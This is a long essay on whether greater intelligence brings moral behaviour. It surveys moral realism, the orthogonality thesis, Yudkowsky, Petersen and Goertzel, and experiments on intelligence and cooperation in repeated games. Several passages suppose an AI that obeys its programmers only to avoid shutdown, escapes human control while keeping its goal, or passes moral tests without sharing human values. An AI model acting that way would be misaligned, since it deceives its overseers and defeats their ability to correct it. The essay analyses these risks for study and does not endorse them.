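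Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes a tradition going back to Kant which holds that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world is thereby ethical. He thinks Christine Korsgaard has perhaps defended it best. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who aims to cause as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly consistent.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong cites an argument by Alan Gewirth that would rule this out. Gewirth held that every agent must, to be consistent, respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Roughly, Caligula can't do anything without freedom, so he must claim a right to it, and whatever gives him that right also gives it to his victims. But Caligula could want freedom, and fight anyone who tried to take it away, without thinking he had a right to it.

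Motivational internalism, as Lu (2026) defines it in *Meta-ethics and AI*, does not settle the matter in Kant's favour. It is only the view that a sincere moral judgment brings "at least a minimal motivation", whereas the third premise requires a motive strong enough to outweigh competing motives. Someone who thinks he ought to give blood may be slightly motivated to go to the clinic but kept away by a much stronger fear of needles.

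An internalist can also say that a machine with no motive to avoid stealing doesn't sincerely judge that stealing is wrong, and knows only that people call it wrong. This protects internalism but makes the second premise harder to defend, since even a very intelligent machine might then only ever know what people call wrong.

The main views about the nature of morality reject different premises:

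| View | What it holds | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Error theory | Moral claims try to describe objective moral facts, but there are none | 1 |
| Non-cognitivism | Moral claims express attitudes or commands and don't try to state truths | 1 |
| Relativism | Moral truths differ between cultures or individuals | 1 |
| Moral scepticism | Nobody can know which moral claims are true | 2 |
| Motivational externalism | A person can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motive to avoid it | 3, as a necessary truth |

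The first and third premises are also hard to accept together. The error theorist J. L. Mackie argued that objective moral facts would be "queer", partly because merely knowing them would have to motivate people, and nothing else in our scientific picture of the world works like that. Realists such as David Brink reply that moral facts are natural facts, grounded in things like human biology, psychology and social practices. A machine could presumably discover such facts. But Brink is an externalist, so he doesn't think that knowing them necessarily motivates anyone.

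Someone can reject the first premise and still care about right and wrong. Häggström quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a realist of this kind but says he is just as certain as the realists that it is wrong to stomp on babies.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Armstrong defends, is only that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. It doesn't mention morality. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and final goals were the perpendicular axes of a graph, there could be agents almost anywhere on it.

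The thesis resembles Hume's view, but Bostrom argued that it doesn't depend on Hume being right. According to Petersen, Bostrom allows that a fully rational agent might have to respond to objective reasons. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at getting what one wants, and an agent could excel at that without responding to such reasons.

Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to become stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if writing down its goal takes five planets' worth of material. He sets such goals aside and defends the thesis for all other goals in three steps.

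**Agents that could exist.** AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward we choose, so we can give it any measurable goal. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong asks us to imagine it designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks no such machine is possible has to say that even AIXI would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even if it badly wanted to build the machine and had a million years to do it.

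**Human-level machines.** Armstrong assumes that if we can build an AI as capable as a person, we can give it any goal that some person has had. He adds that people pursue an even wider range of goals as means to something else. For example, a clerk who needs the salary may spend years perfecting a filing system he doesn't care about. A designer could combine the clerk and his employer in one program, which would pursue the employer's goal with the clerk's intelligence.

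Suppose a human-level machine whose only goal is to make paperclips designs a more intelligent successor. It will try to give the successor the same goal, because a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips. If all superintelligent machines converge on a few goals, every such attempt must fail, even when the designer knows the successor's goal might change and takes precautions.

Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. The human-level machine could ask it which of its options would produce the most paperclips, and the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. If the oracle would refuse to help, as a believer in convergence could say, then nobody could build a system that only made predictions, even though every good planner needs a part that does this.

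These are good arguments that highly intelligent agents with bad goals are possible, which contradicts the strongest version of the convergence claim. They are weaker arguments against the claim that intelligence tends to improve values. Armstrong says that his last two steps make the thesis more likely but don't prove it, and that real designers will probably aim for a narrow range of goals.

He also deliberately leaves moral realism aside, because nobody can currently settle it by observation. A follower of Kant could therefore object to the first step. AIXI pursues its reward because its inventor defined it that way, which doesn't show that a mind that understood morality would do the same. But AIXI wouldn't have to understand morality in Kant's sense to obtain its reward.

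### Is there an argument that would convince every mind?

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky considers every mind whose specification fits in a trillion bits. There are more than 2^1,000,000,000,000 such specifications, so a claim about all of these minds has an enormous number of chances to be false. He concludes that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind won't accept it.

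Yudkowsky's other reason is that accepting an argument is a physical event. Suppose a machine accepts an argument when the output of a certain transistor reaches +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine in which the output is −3 volts at that moment, and it would reject the argument. Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside every machine that can look over the program and overrule it.

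Two minds can correctly apply the same rules of probability to the same evidence and still reach different conclusions. Suppose two people draw five balls from a barrel, four red and one white. Someone who began by treating every mixture of red and white as equally likely will give the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Someone who was certain that the barrel started with six of each will say 2/7, because it now holds two red balls and five white ones.

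Removing all of a mind's starting assumptions would leave it nothing to reason with, rather than make it a perfectly unbiased judge of arguments. Yudkowsky compares what is left to a rock.

He is right that no argument convinces every possible mind, but this proves less about intelligent minds. Some possible mind also rejects the proof that 91 is 7 times 13, yet we expect intelligent minds to agree about arithmetic, partly because a mind that got it wrong would keep failing at things it wanted to do. Moral mistakes need not cause such failures. A poisoner has to get the dose right to succeed, but can do so while seeing nothing wrong with murder.

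### Does general intelligence include ethics?

Some moral realists argue by analogy with mathematics that reasoning may be able to reach moral truths. People evolved the ability to reason because it helped them survive and reproduce, yet they have used it to prove theorems that would not have helped their ancestors do either. These realists add that a machine that could outwit all of humanity would have to be very good at mathematics, engineering and psychology, and that it would be strange if it failed only at ethics.

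The philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man with "Future Tuesday Indifference" may seem to support the view that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it. The man cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will hate it. Parfit thought this was irrational. If a final goal can be irrational, the goal of turning people into paperclips may be irrational too, and a very intelligent machine might recognize this and abandon the goal.

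But the man isn't wrong about pain, the calendar or how he will feel on Tuesday, so more knowledge and faster reasoning might not change what he cares about. Intelligence would correct him only if it included the ability to see what is worth caring about, and we can't assume that a machine has this ability just because it is good at everything else.

According to Häggström, Müller and Cannon reduce the case for existential risk from AI to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about general intelligence and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is narrower.

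A generally superintelligent machine would surpass people at ethical reasoning too. Müller and Cannon imagine one whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of these things couldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad.

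Häggström answers that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A machine good enough at achieving its goals could escape human control whether or not it was good at ethics. I think this adequately answers the objection that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence".

He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. An intelligent machine can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. It can also consider the claim that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "likely to lose games of Go", killing everyone isn't bad when it leaves the number of wins unchanged. If "bad" means "likely to reduce pleasure or increase suffering", the machine will agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on anyway, because it cares only about Go.

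Häggström argues that a machine deciding whether it has the wrong goal would need a standard for comparing goals, and that the only standard it has is its present goal. A paperclip maker considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would nearly always go on making paperclips.

In exceptional cases, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would adopt a different goal because doing so would result in more paperclips. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

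The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that changed its mind in this way would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He admits that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable goal like making paperclips. If the first three premises about moral truth are correct, it can't. The answer to Müller and Cannon's question about the generally intelligent machine therefore depends on those premises, so the question doesn't give us a separate reason to accept them.

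### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen doubts that a machine could start with a goal as definite as the one Häggström gives his paperclip maker. The goal of making paperclips leaves open whether a staple counts, or a clip that is 20 nanometres long, or one that snaps as soon as anyone uses it. It also leaves open whether a clip counts if the machine has already turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into paperclips. Nobody could answer every question like this in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

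But learning a final goal looks impossible. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to reveal a deeper goal it had all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

His solution is coherence. The machine can adjust its goals, beliefs and plans until they fit together, without treating any as fixed. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this process but too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value good cheer over money.

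Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman called Hortense who has Future Tuesday Indifference. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she hires thugs to drag her there. She is more like two people at war than one person with a plan.
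2. For software, there is no sharp line between a future self and somebody else, because programs can copy themselves, exchange memories and redesign themselves. What connects such agents over time is a shared goal, or "teleological thread".
3. The thread also runs backwards. The machine got its goal from its designers, so it will work out the details by asking what they wanted. They wanted useful paperclips, and a paperclip is useful only if there are people with papers to hold together.
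4. The designers' goals are connected with other people's in the same way. The machine will therefore try to find a goal that fits with everyone's, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

The third and fourth steps are the weakest. A son who knows that his parents raised him to take over their farm, and understands exactly why, can still become a dentist without being incoherent. A machine could likewise use its designers' intentions to find out what they meant by "paperclip" and ignore the rest of what they wanted. Coherence also doesn't require the machine to include everyone's goals among its own. If its plans conflict with other people's welfare, it can stay coherent by giving their welfare no weight.

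Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He accepts that his argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many copies as possible of one exact piece of metal.

### Values that come from upbringing

Other critics of Bostrom make weaker claims that don't depend on moral truth. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel discusses one such claim, made by Richard Loosemore, in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

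Loosemore imagines a machine that correctly follows a long series of instructions, such as putting a red block on a green one, turning off the lights and writing a sonnet. Its programmers then tell it to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, although it knows that nobody meant this. Loosemore asks why it didn't make such mistakes before, such as writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block. He argues that a machine that ignored what it knew people meant would have failed long before it became dangerous.

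This is a good objection to stories about machines that are brilliant at everything except understanding instructions. But a machine might have followed its earlier instructions for another reason, such as to keep its programmers from switching it off. We could then infer little from its obedience about what it would do once they could no longer switch it off.

Goertzel's "Value Learning Thesis" is that a machine will very probably come to hold human values if people teach it those values consistently and in real situations while its intelligence grows to the human level. He assumes that the machine has little computing power to spare, and he reasons that holding the values takes less work than faking them. Human liars likewise have to keep track of their lies, and people who live in a foreign culture for a long time often adopt its customs sincerely.

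This argument seems plausible when its conditions hold, but it may get weaker as intelligence increases, because a more powerful machine is likely to have more computing power to spare. It also applies to whatever values the teachers have, so a machine raised by slaveholders would have sincerely believed in slavery.

Goertzel's second thesis is about a machine that improves itself cautiously, reverses any change it regrets, and believes that minds can move from brains to computers without losing anything important. He expects it to develop much as people with the same values would if they improved themselves in the same way. He doesn't expect the values they start with to survive. Even if each version finds the next one acceptable, the first might be horrified by the last.

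Goertzel suspects that nearly all superintelligent minds will eventually share a few abstract values, such as joy, growth and choice. But he adds that these values probably allow for many particular value systems that we would find abhorrent, so this agreement offers little comfort to people who hope that intelligence leads to morality.

### Would reflection bring people together?

In its essay, Forethought considers how people's values might change if they had superintelligent advisers and could run simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years. It accepts that much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which these advisers could correct. But it doubts that most people would then agree on the right view and act on it.

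Present agreement is a poor guide to whether people would still agree if they had more power or reflected for longer. Some people think only pleasure matters in a life, and others think getting what one wants is what matters. Both favour good health, because it usually brings more of each. If they had the power to redesign human life, the first group might create a state of constant bliss in which people hardly wanted anything, and the second might find that life nearly worthless. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk in which two people start at the same place but head in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

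If there is a moral truth and reflection tends to lead towards it, reflection should move people towards the same moral views. Forethought argues that even then, the true morality would probably strike most people as strange, and they might not follow it even if they could discover it. Moral beliefs may not necessarily motivate action, in which case people may accept the truth and do nothing about it. If they do motivate action, people may avoid learning the truth, as some already avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity.

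The second possibility could apply to Häggström's paperclip maker too. If it suspected that learning the truth about ethics would make it give up paperclips, its present goal would give it a reason to avoid finding out. It could still learn the truth by accident, for instance while studying ethics to predict what people will do.

People have sometimes accepted moral views that their ancestors found absurd. But Forethought points out that much of this progress happened because people who suffered discrimination protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this.

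If there is no independent moral truth, Forethought sees even less reason to expect agreement. Even two people who both wanted to create as much pleasure as possible could easily disagree about what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it, because of their starting points and ways of reflecting.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a middle position between convergence on a single goal and almost unlimited variety. Reflection might lead to a limited number of stable goals, with an agent's starting point determining which one it reached. If so, making a machine more intelligent wouldn't be enough to make it good, but its designers could improve its chances by giving it the right starting values.

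Lu asks what we should think if a superintelligence surpassed us at moral reasoning and reached conclusions we found alien or even incomprehensible. A relativist could tolerate the disagreement by saying that the superintelligence has different background assumptions from ours. But relativists usually justify such tolerance by saying that we would probably agree with people from another culture if we had grown up in it, and nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. Relativism also gives us no way to settle a disagreement with the machine about whether humanity should survive.

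Moral realists seem committed to saying that a machine better than people at ethics is more likely to be right. They would then have reason to defer to it even if it cared more about stabilising galaxies than about people. Lu worries that such deference could lead people to rely on the machine too much and endanger their own existence.

The realist's answer also assumes that we can tell whether the machine is better at ethics. Lu suggests that an ethics we couldn't understand would be a significant sign of superintelligence. But a machine with terrible values that was very good at planning might also reach conclusions that seemed alien to us. We could test the machine on simple cases, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and see whether its reasons made sense to us. But any machine that understood our values well enough could pass this test without sharing them.

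## Does intelligence make cooperation pay, and is that morality?

Intelligence could also improve behaviour even if there are no moral truths to discover. Someone who cares only about herself may be clever enough to see that honesty is in her interest, because people stop dealing with those who cheat them.

Suppose two stamp collectors, Anna and Ben, swap stamps by post. Each can cooperate by sending a good stamp or defect by sending a damaged one. The table shows what each gains.

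| | Ben sends a good stamp | Ben sends a damaged stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sends a good stamp | Anna 3, Ben 3 | Anna 0, Ben 5 |
| Anna sends a damaged stamp | Anna 5, Ben 0 | Anna 1, Ben 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Anna gains more by sending a damaged stamp whatever Ben sends, and the same is true of Ben. If they swap only once and care only about stamps, they will get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Greater intelligence would only help them see the reason to cheat.

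### When cheating stops paying

Things change if they may swap again. Economists call the four payoffs *T*, the temptation to cheat (5), *R*, the reward for cooperating (3), *P*, the punishment when both cheat (1), and *S*, the sucker's payoff (0). Let δ be the probability that each swap is followed by another. Suppose Ben sends good stamps until Anna cheats him, then sends damaged ones forever.

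If Anna is always honest, she can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If she cheats now, she gets *T* once and *P* from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Honesty is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If the chance of another swap is 75%, honesty is worth 12 to Anna and cheating is worth 8. If it is 25%, honesty is worth 4 and cheating is worth about 5.3.

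Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Anna and Ben both expect damaged stamps, neither gains by being the only honest one. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants, and found that many people defect even when cooperation could last. Experience made people respond much more strongly to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, the estimates imply that raising this chance from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation at the start of a game by 14 percentage points among beginners and by 61 points among people playing their fifteenth game.

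Intelligence could help Anna in several ways. She needs foresight. If the chance of another swap is 80% but she gives next month's gains only 60% of the weight of this month's, her effective δ is 0.48 and she will cheat. She also needs to stick to her strategy. If she and Ben each make a mistake in 1% of swaps, they have a 67% chance of getting through twenty swaps without one, but at 5% the chance falls to 13%. And she has to judge whether Ben will cooperate if she does.

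But cleverness can also backfire. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, using the payoffs in the table. The simplest of the 14 entries won. It was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies what its partner did in the previous one. A rival program was a version of tit for tat that occasionally added an extra defection. When the two played each other, each defection provoked another, and both finished with less than half the points they would have earned by cooperating throughout. Tit for tat also won a second tournament with 62 entries, although it can never score more than its partner in any game. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) mentions one of the lessons people drew from these tournaments, "don't be envious".

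Tit for tat doesn't suit every situation. Because it forgives so quickly, Anna could cheat Ben every other month and collect 5, then 0, then 5 again. Over two months this is worth 5 to her, while honesty is worth 3 + 3δ, so she does better by cheating if δ is below two-thirds. Which program does best also depends on the other programs in the tournament. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program would have won the first tournament, but when somebody entered it in the second, it came 24th.

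### Groups sorted by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether intelligent people cooperate more in these games. They gave university students a reasoning test that involves completing visual patterns. On a later day, the students who had scored above the median played in separate groups from the rest, without knowing why. In the main experiment, 66 students played in the higher-scoring groups and 64 in the lower-scoring ones. The students played for real money, with *T* = 50, *R* = 48, *P* = 25 and *S* = 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, and when a game ended the students changed partners.

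Higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to 80–90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones.

When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one higher-scoring session. The threshold doesn't explain this, because it is only 2/25, or 8%, with these payoffs, but trust may. Suppose every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating earns more on average than defecting if at least 16% of partners are of the second kind. With a 50% chance, that minimum rises to 38%.

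Intelligence also made little difference in two other games. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 48 each if they both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Both kinds of group soon settled on the stag. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players must agree on who gets 48 and who gets 25, and both get nothing if they fail. Higher-scoring players took turns more often, but the groups earned about the same.

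Proto and colleagues attribute the pattern to the temptation of an immediate gain. Two people who are hunting a stag together lose by switching to a hare, so they have no reason to switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner is cooperating can always gain two points now by defecting, but loses more points later. Lower-scoring players defected more often just after both sides had cooperated. These lapses were rare, but each one made the partner less likely to cooperate, so their effects built up. In a fourth game that also offered an immediate gain from breaking a profitable arrangement, the higher-scoring groups again did better.

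This is good evidence that intelligence can help selfish people cooperate. However, the researchers sorted people by intelligence and didn't change it, so something else that goes with high test scores might be responsible. They found no important personality differences between the two kinds of group in the main experiment.

There is little sign that the higher scorers cared more about their partners. When the researchers asked some students whether they had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups gave similar answers. In another version of the experiment, the researchers grouped students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but most of the difference later disappeared.

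### What happens when people of different ability meet

People rarely deal only with others of similar intelligence. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) repeated the experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg and put about half of them in mixed groups. The separated groups behaved much as before, although the lower-scoring ones eventually cooperated more than in the first study. On average, mixed groups cooperated and earned more than separated ones. Lower-scoring players did better in mixed groups than among themselves, but higher-scoring players did worse.

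In mixed groups, the higher-scoring players were also less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cheated them than they were when everyone had a high score. Proto and colleagues argue that we should expect this from people adapting to partners who make more mistakes. In their mathematical model, forgiving strategies do worse as errors become more common, and if errors are common enough, only constant defection survives.

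Players in these experiments didn't know how their partners had scored. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that telling players their partners' scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players were less trusting of lower-scoring partners. In a version of the Battle of the Sexes where the two prizes were similar, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

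Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the need for trust by having people play against a computer. The players knew that it would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, the threshold for the chance of another round was again one half. Hardly anyone played perfectly, but in the first round students cooperated only 10% of the time when the chance of another round was 10%, and 76% when it was 70%. Kindness towards the other player is very unlikely to explain this, because the other player was a computer.

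People who did better on a test of careful thinking earned more, but they were also more likely to cooperate for a while and then defect in the round they guessed would be the last. The guess was a mistake, since every round had the same chance of being the last, but outside the laboratory people often know when a relationship is about to end. If Anna and Ben both know that their twentieth swap is the last, neither has a selfish reason to be honest in it. Then neither has anything to lose by cheating in the nineteenth, and so on back to the first. As in Hofstadter's puzzle about the classmates and the buttons, the players who reason furthest ahead may be the first to stop cooperating.

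### Is it better to be honest or to seem honest?

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interest can justify honesty even when a person could cheat and get away with it. He distinguished straightforward maximisers, who break an agreement whenever they would gain by it, from constrained maximisers, who keep fair agreements with people they expect to keep theirs, even if they would gain by cheating. Gauthier thought constrained maximisers do better overall, because other people can partly see what they are like and offer them deals that a cheat wouldn't get.

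We can check this with the stamp payoffs. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that a cheat fools one of them. In a single swap with a stranger, the two kinds of people can expect these gains:

- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

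Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers and that they recognise each other 80% of the time. If cheats fool them 20% of the time, a constrained maximiser can expect a payoff of 1.7 and a cheat 1.4. At 40%, the constrained maximiser can expect 1.6 and the cheat 1.8.

So Gauthier's argument works only if people are good at telling who is honest. The obvious objection is that people do best if they seem honest and cheat when nobody will find out. Gauthier could reply that the safest way to seem honest is to be honest, because keeping up the appearance is difficult. That may well be true of most people, who blush and contradict themselves when they lie. But intelligence makes some people better at spotting liars and others better at lying, and the argument doesn't show that the first effect is larger.

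Derek Parfit raised a different objection. He argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. If a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens the safe, the man might take a drug that makes him too irrational to respond to threats. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Likewise, it may be rational for Anna to become someone who keeps her word, even if keeping it on a particular occasion is irrational. The objection matters less for convergence, because if Anna has become that kind of person, she will send the good stamp anyway.

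### People with nothing to offer

Now suppose Anna already owns every stamp Ben has. Nothing he sends can benefit her, and he has no other way to reward or punish her. Her payoff from cheating is the same whether he cooperates or retaliates, so *T* equals *P*. The condition for honesty, δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, becomes 0 ≥ T − R, which is false whenever she loses anything by sending a good stamp, even if she is certain to deal with Ben forever.

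Hume imagined creatures who could reason but were so much weaker than us that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. Gauthier likewise accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a compromise weighted by power is unfair to "the weak and voiceless", and that it represents animals only as far as some people sympathise with them.

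Even so, a powerful person may have selfish reasons for restraint. She might lose her power one day, or the people she mistreats might join forces. But neither reason protects those who will never have any power, such as chickens. Having something the strong want isn't enough to protect the weak either. Slaveholders depended on other people's work, but they got it by force, so they didn't need to offer fair terms.

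This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that self-interest will make intelligence and morality converge. A person who becomes far more intelligent than everyone around her may gain less from cooperating with them, and they may be less able to resist her. Self-interest would then give her less reason to treat them well, just as her decisions began to affect them more.

### Does cooperation for gain count as morality?

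One answer is that morality has always been a way of making cooperation work. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that it began as a set of norms for enforcing fair play, which helped groups escape prisoner's dilemmas. People who felt that these norms were objectively right would have followed them even when they thought they were alone, and so would have done better when somebody was secretly watching. If this is correct, the benefits of cooperation help explain why people have consciences, and it would be odd not to call the result morality.

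The other answer is that a moral person does the right thing for the right reason. Kant described a shopkeeper who does what duty requires by charging everyone the same price, even an inexperienced child, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. We learn what he values when honesty stops being profitable, for instance on the day before he sells the shop and moves abroad.

The two answers are compatible if we separate a motive from its origin. A woman who learned to be honest because it was profitable may now be honest even when it costs her money, and that motive is moral whatever produced it. But the higher-scoring students didn't need such a motive to cooperate, since cooperating earned them more.

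Cooperation can also be wrong. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the two players are criminals, and they cooperate by refusing to give evidence against each other. The accountant and her colleague could cooperate by hiding each other's false claims for years at their employer's expense. The arrangement would last longer if they were intelligent enough to think ahead, keep their stories consistent and resist betraying each other.

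## Are more intelligent people morally better?

The higher-scoring students in the repeated games cooperated because it benefited them, so their behaviour tells us little about whether intelligent people are morally better. Psychologists have looked for a connection between intelligence and morality in how people reason about moral problems, how fairly they treat evidence, and how they behave. Someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, the accountant's colleague could write a thoughtful essay on honesty and then file another expense claim for a trip he never made.

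Much of this research reports correlations. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that we could predict from the other. If intelligence and generosity had a correlation of 0.3, for example, intelligence would predict 9% of the variation in generosity.

### Skill in moral reasoning

In the 1950s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began asking boys about moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz has a dying wife. A chemist sells the only drug that might save her, and charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg was more interested in the reasons people gave than in whether they approved of the theft, and he sorted those reasons into six stages. The table shows how the accountant might defend reporting her colleague at each stage.

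| Stage | What makes an act right | Her reason for reporting him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | I'll be in trouble if they find out I knew |
| 2 | Getting something in return | The firm may reward me |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of people close to us | My family would be ashamed if I covered for a thief |
| 4 | Keeping the law and social order | No firm can work if its staff ignore the rules |
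| 5 | Respecting rights and fair agreements | Everyone has reason to agree to rules that protect their property |
| 6 | Following principles that apply to everyone | I would accept this principle whether I were the owner, the thief or his child |

She could also defend keeping quiet at every stage, for reasons ranging from fear of his revenge to a principle about promises. Kohlberg thought that people move through the stages in order and that few reach the last ones. He also thought each stage requires a certain level of logical ability, but that someone can have the ability and stay at a lower stage. So even in Kohlberg's theory, which supports convergence more than most theories do, intelligence is necessary for the best moral reasoning but doesn't guarantee it.

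Interviews take a long time to score, so in the 1970s the psychologist James Rest wrote a questionnaire called the Defining Issues Test. It works like this:

1. The person reads a dilemma, such as Heinz's, and says what he should do.
2. She rates the importance of 12 considerations, such as whether a community should uphold its laws.
3. She ranks the four most important, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.
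4. After six dilemmas, her main score is the percentage of the 60 points that she gave to considerations from stages 5 and 6.

Someone who gives those considerations 24 points scores 40, which is about average for an adult. Rest also included some impressive-sounding but meaningless statements to catch people who pick whatever sounds most sophisticated.

Scores on the Defining Issues Test, a measure of moral reasoning, usually correlate with measures of cognitive ability at between 0.2 and 0.5. In 1995 the psychologists Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued from studies of gifted adolescents that these students' high scores reflect their verbal ability. James Rest and his colleagues replied in 1999 that verbal ability couldn't explain everything the scores predict.

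A 1983 study by the psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues raises a different doubt about the test. They asked students to retake it, answering as a political radical would. Conservative and moderate students scored higher the second time, although their moral reasoning hadn't improved. They must already have understood the considerations that earn a high score, but not thought them the most important. A clever person with no moral concern could presumably get a high score too.

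The connection with behaviour is weaker. Reviews of the early research typically found correlations of about 0.3 or less between scores on tests of moral judgment and measures of conduct. The link is stronger when young offenders are compared with other adolescents. A 2006 meta-analysis by Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 such comparisons and found that the offenders' moral judgment was on average 0.76 standard deviations lower. But people may adopt self-serving reasons after breaking the law, so we can't assume that poor reasoning led to the crimes.

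Intelligent people don't seem to hold moral values more strongly either. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes research in which people with higher cognitive ability tended to endorse all the moral values measured less strongly. The pattern appeared in two independent studies and was the same for men and women. This doesn't show that intelligent people behave worse. They may just be more reluctant to agree strongly with general statements because they can think of exceptions.

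### Do numerate people bend the numbers?

A person with good values can still act badly if she gets the facts wrong, and she may get them wrong because she wants a particular answer. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Intelligence might protect people from motivated reasoning or make them better at it.

In a well-known experiment, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of made-up results. Some people saw a test of a skin cream, and others saw a comparison of cities that had and hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* sets out one version of the gun data:

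| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298) and in 84% of those without (107 out of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. Most people conclude that gun control increases crime because 223 is the biggest number, but the first row has more cities, so we have to compare proportions. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer.

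They also measured numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers, using nine questions. 59% of participants misread the table they saw. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% of those who saw the skin cream version read it correctly, whatever their politics, compared with only 57% of those who saw the gun version.

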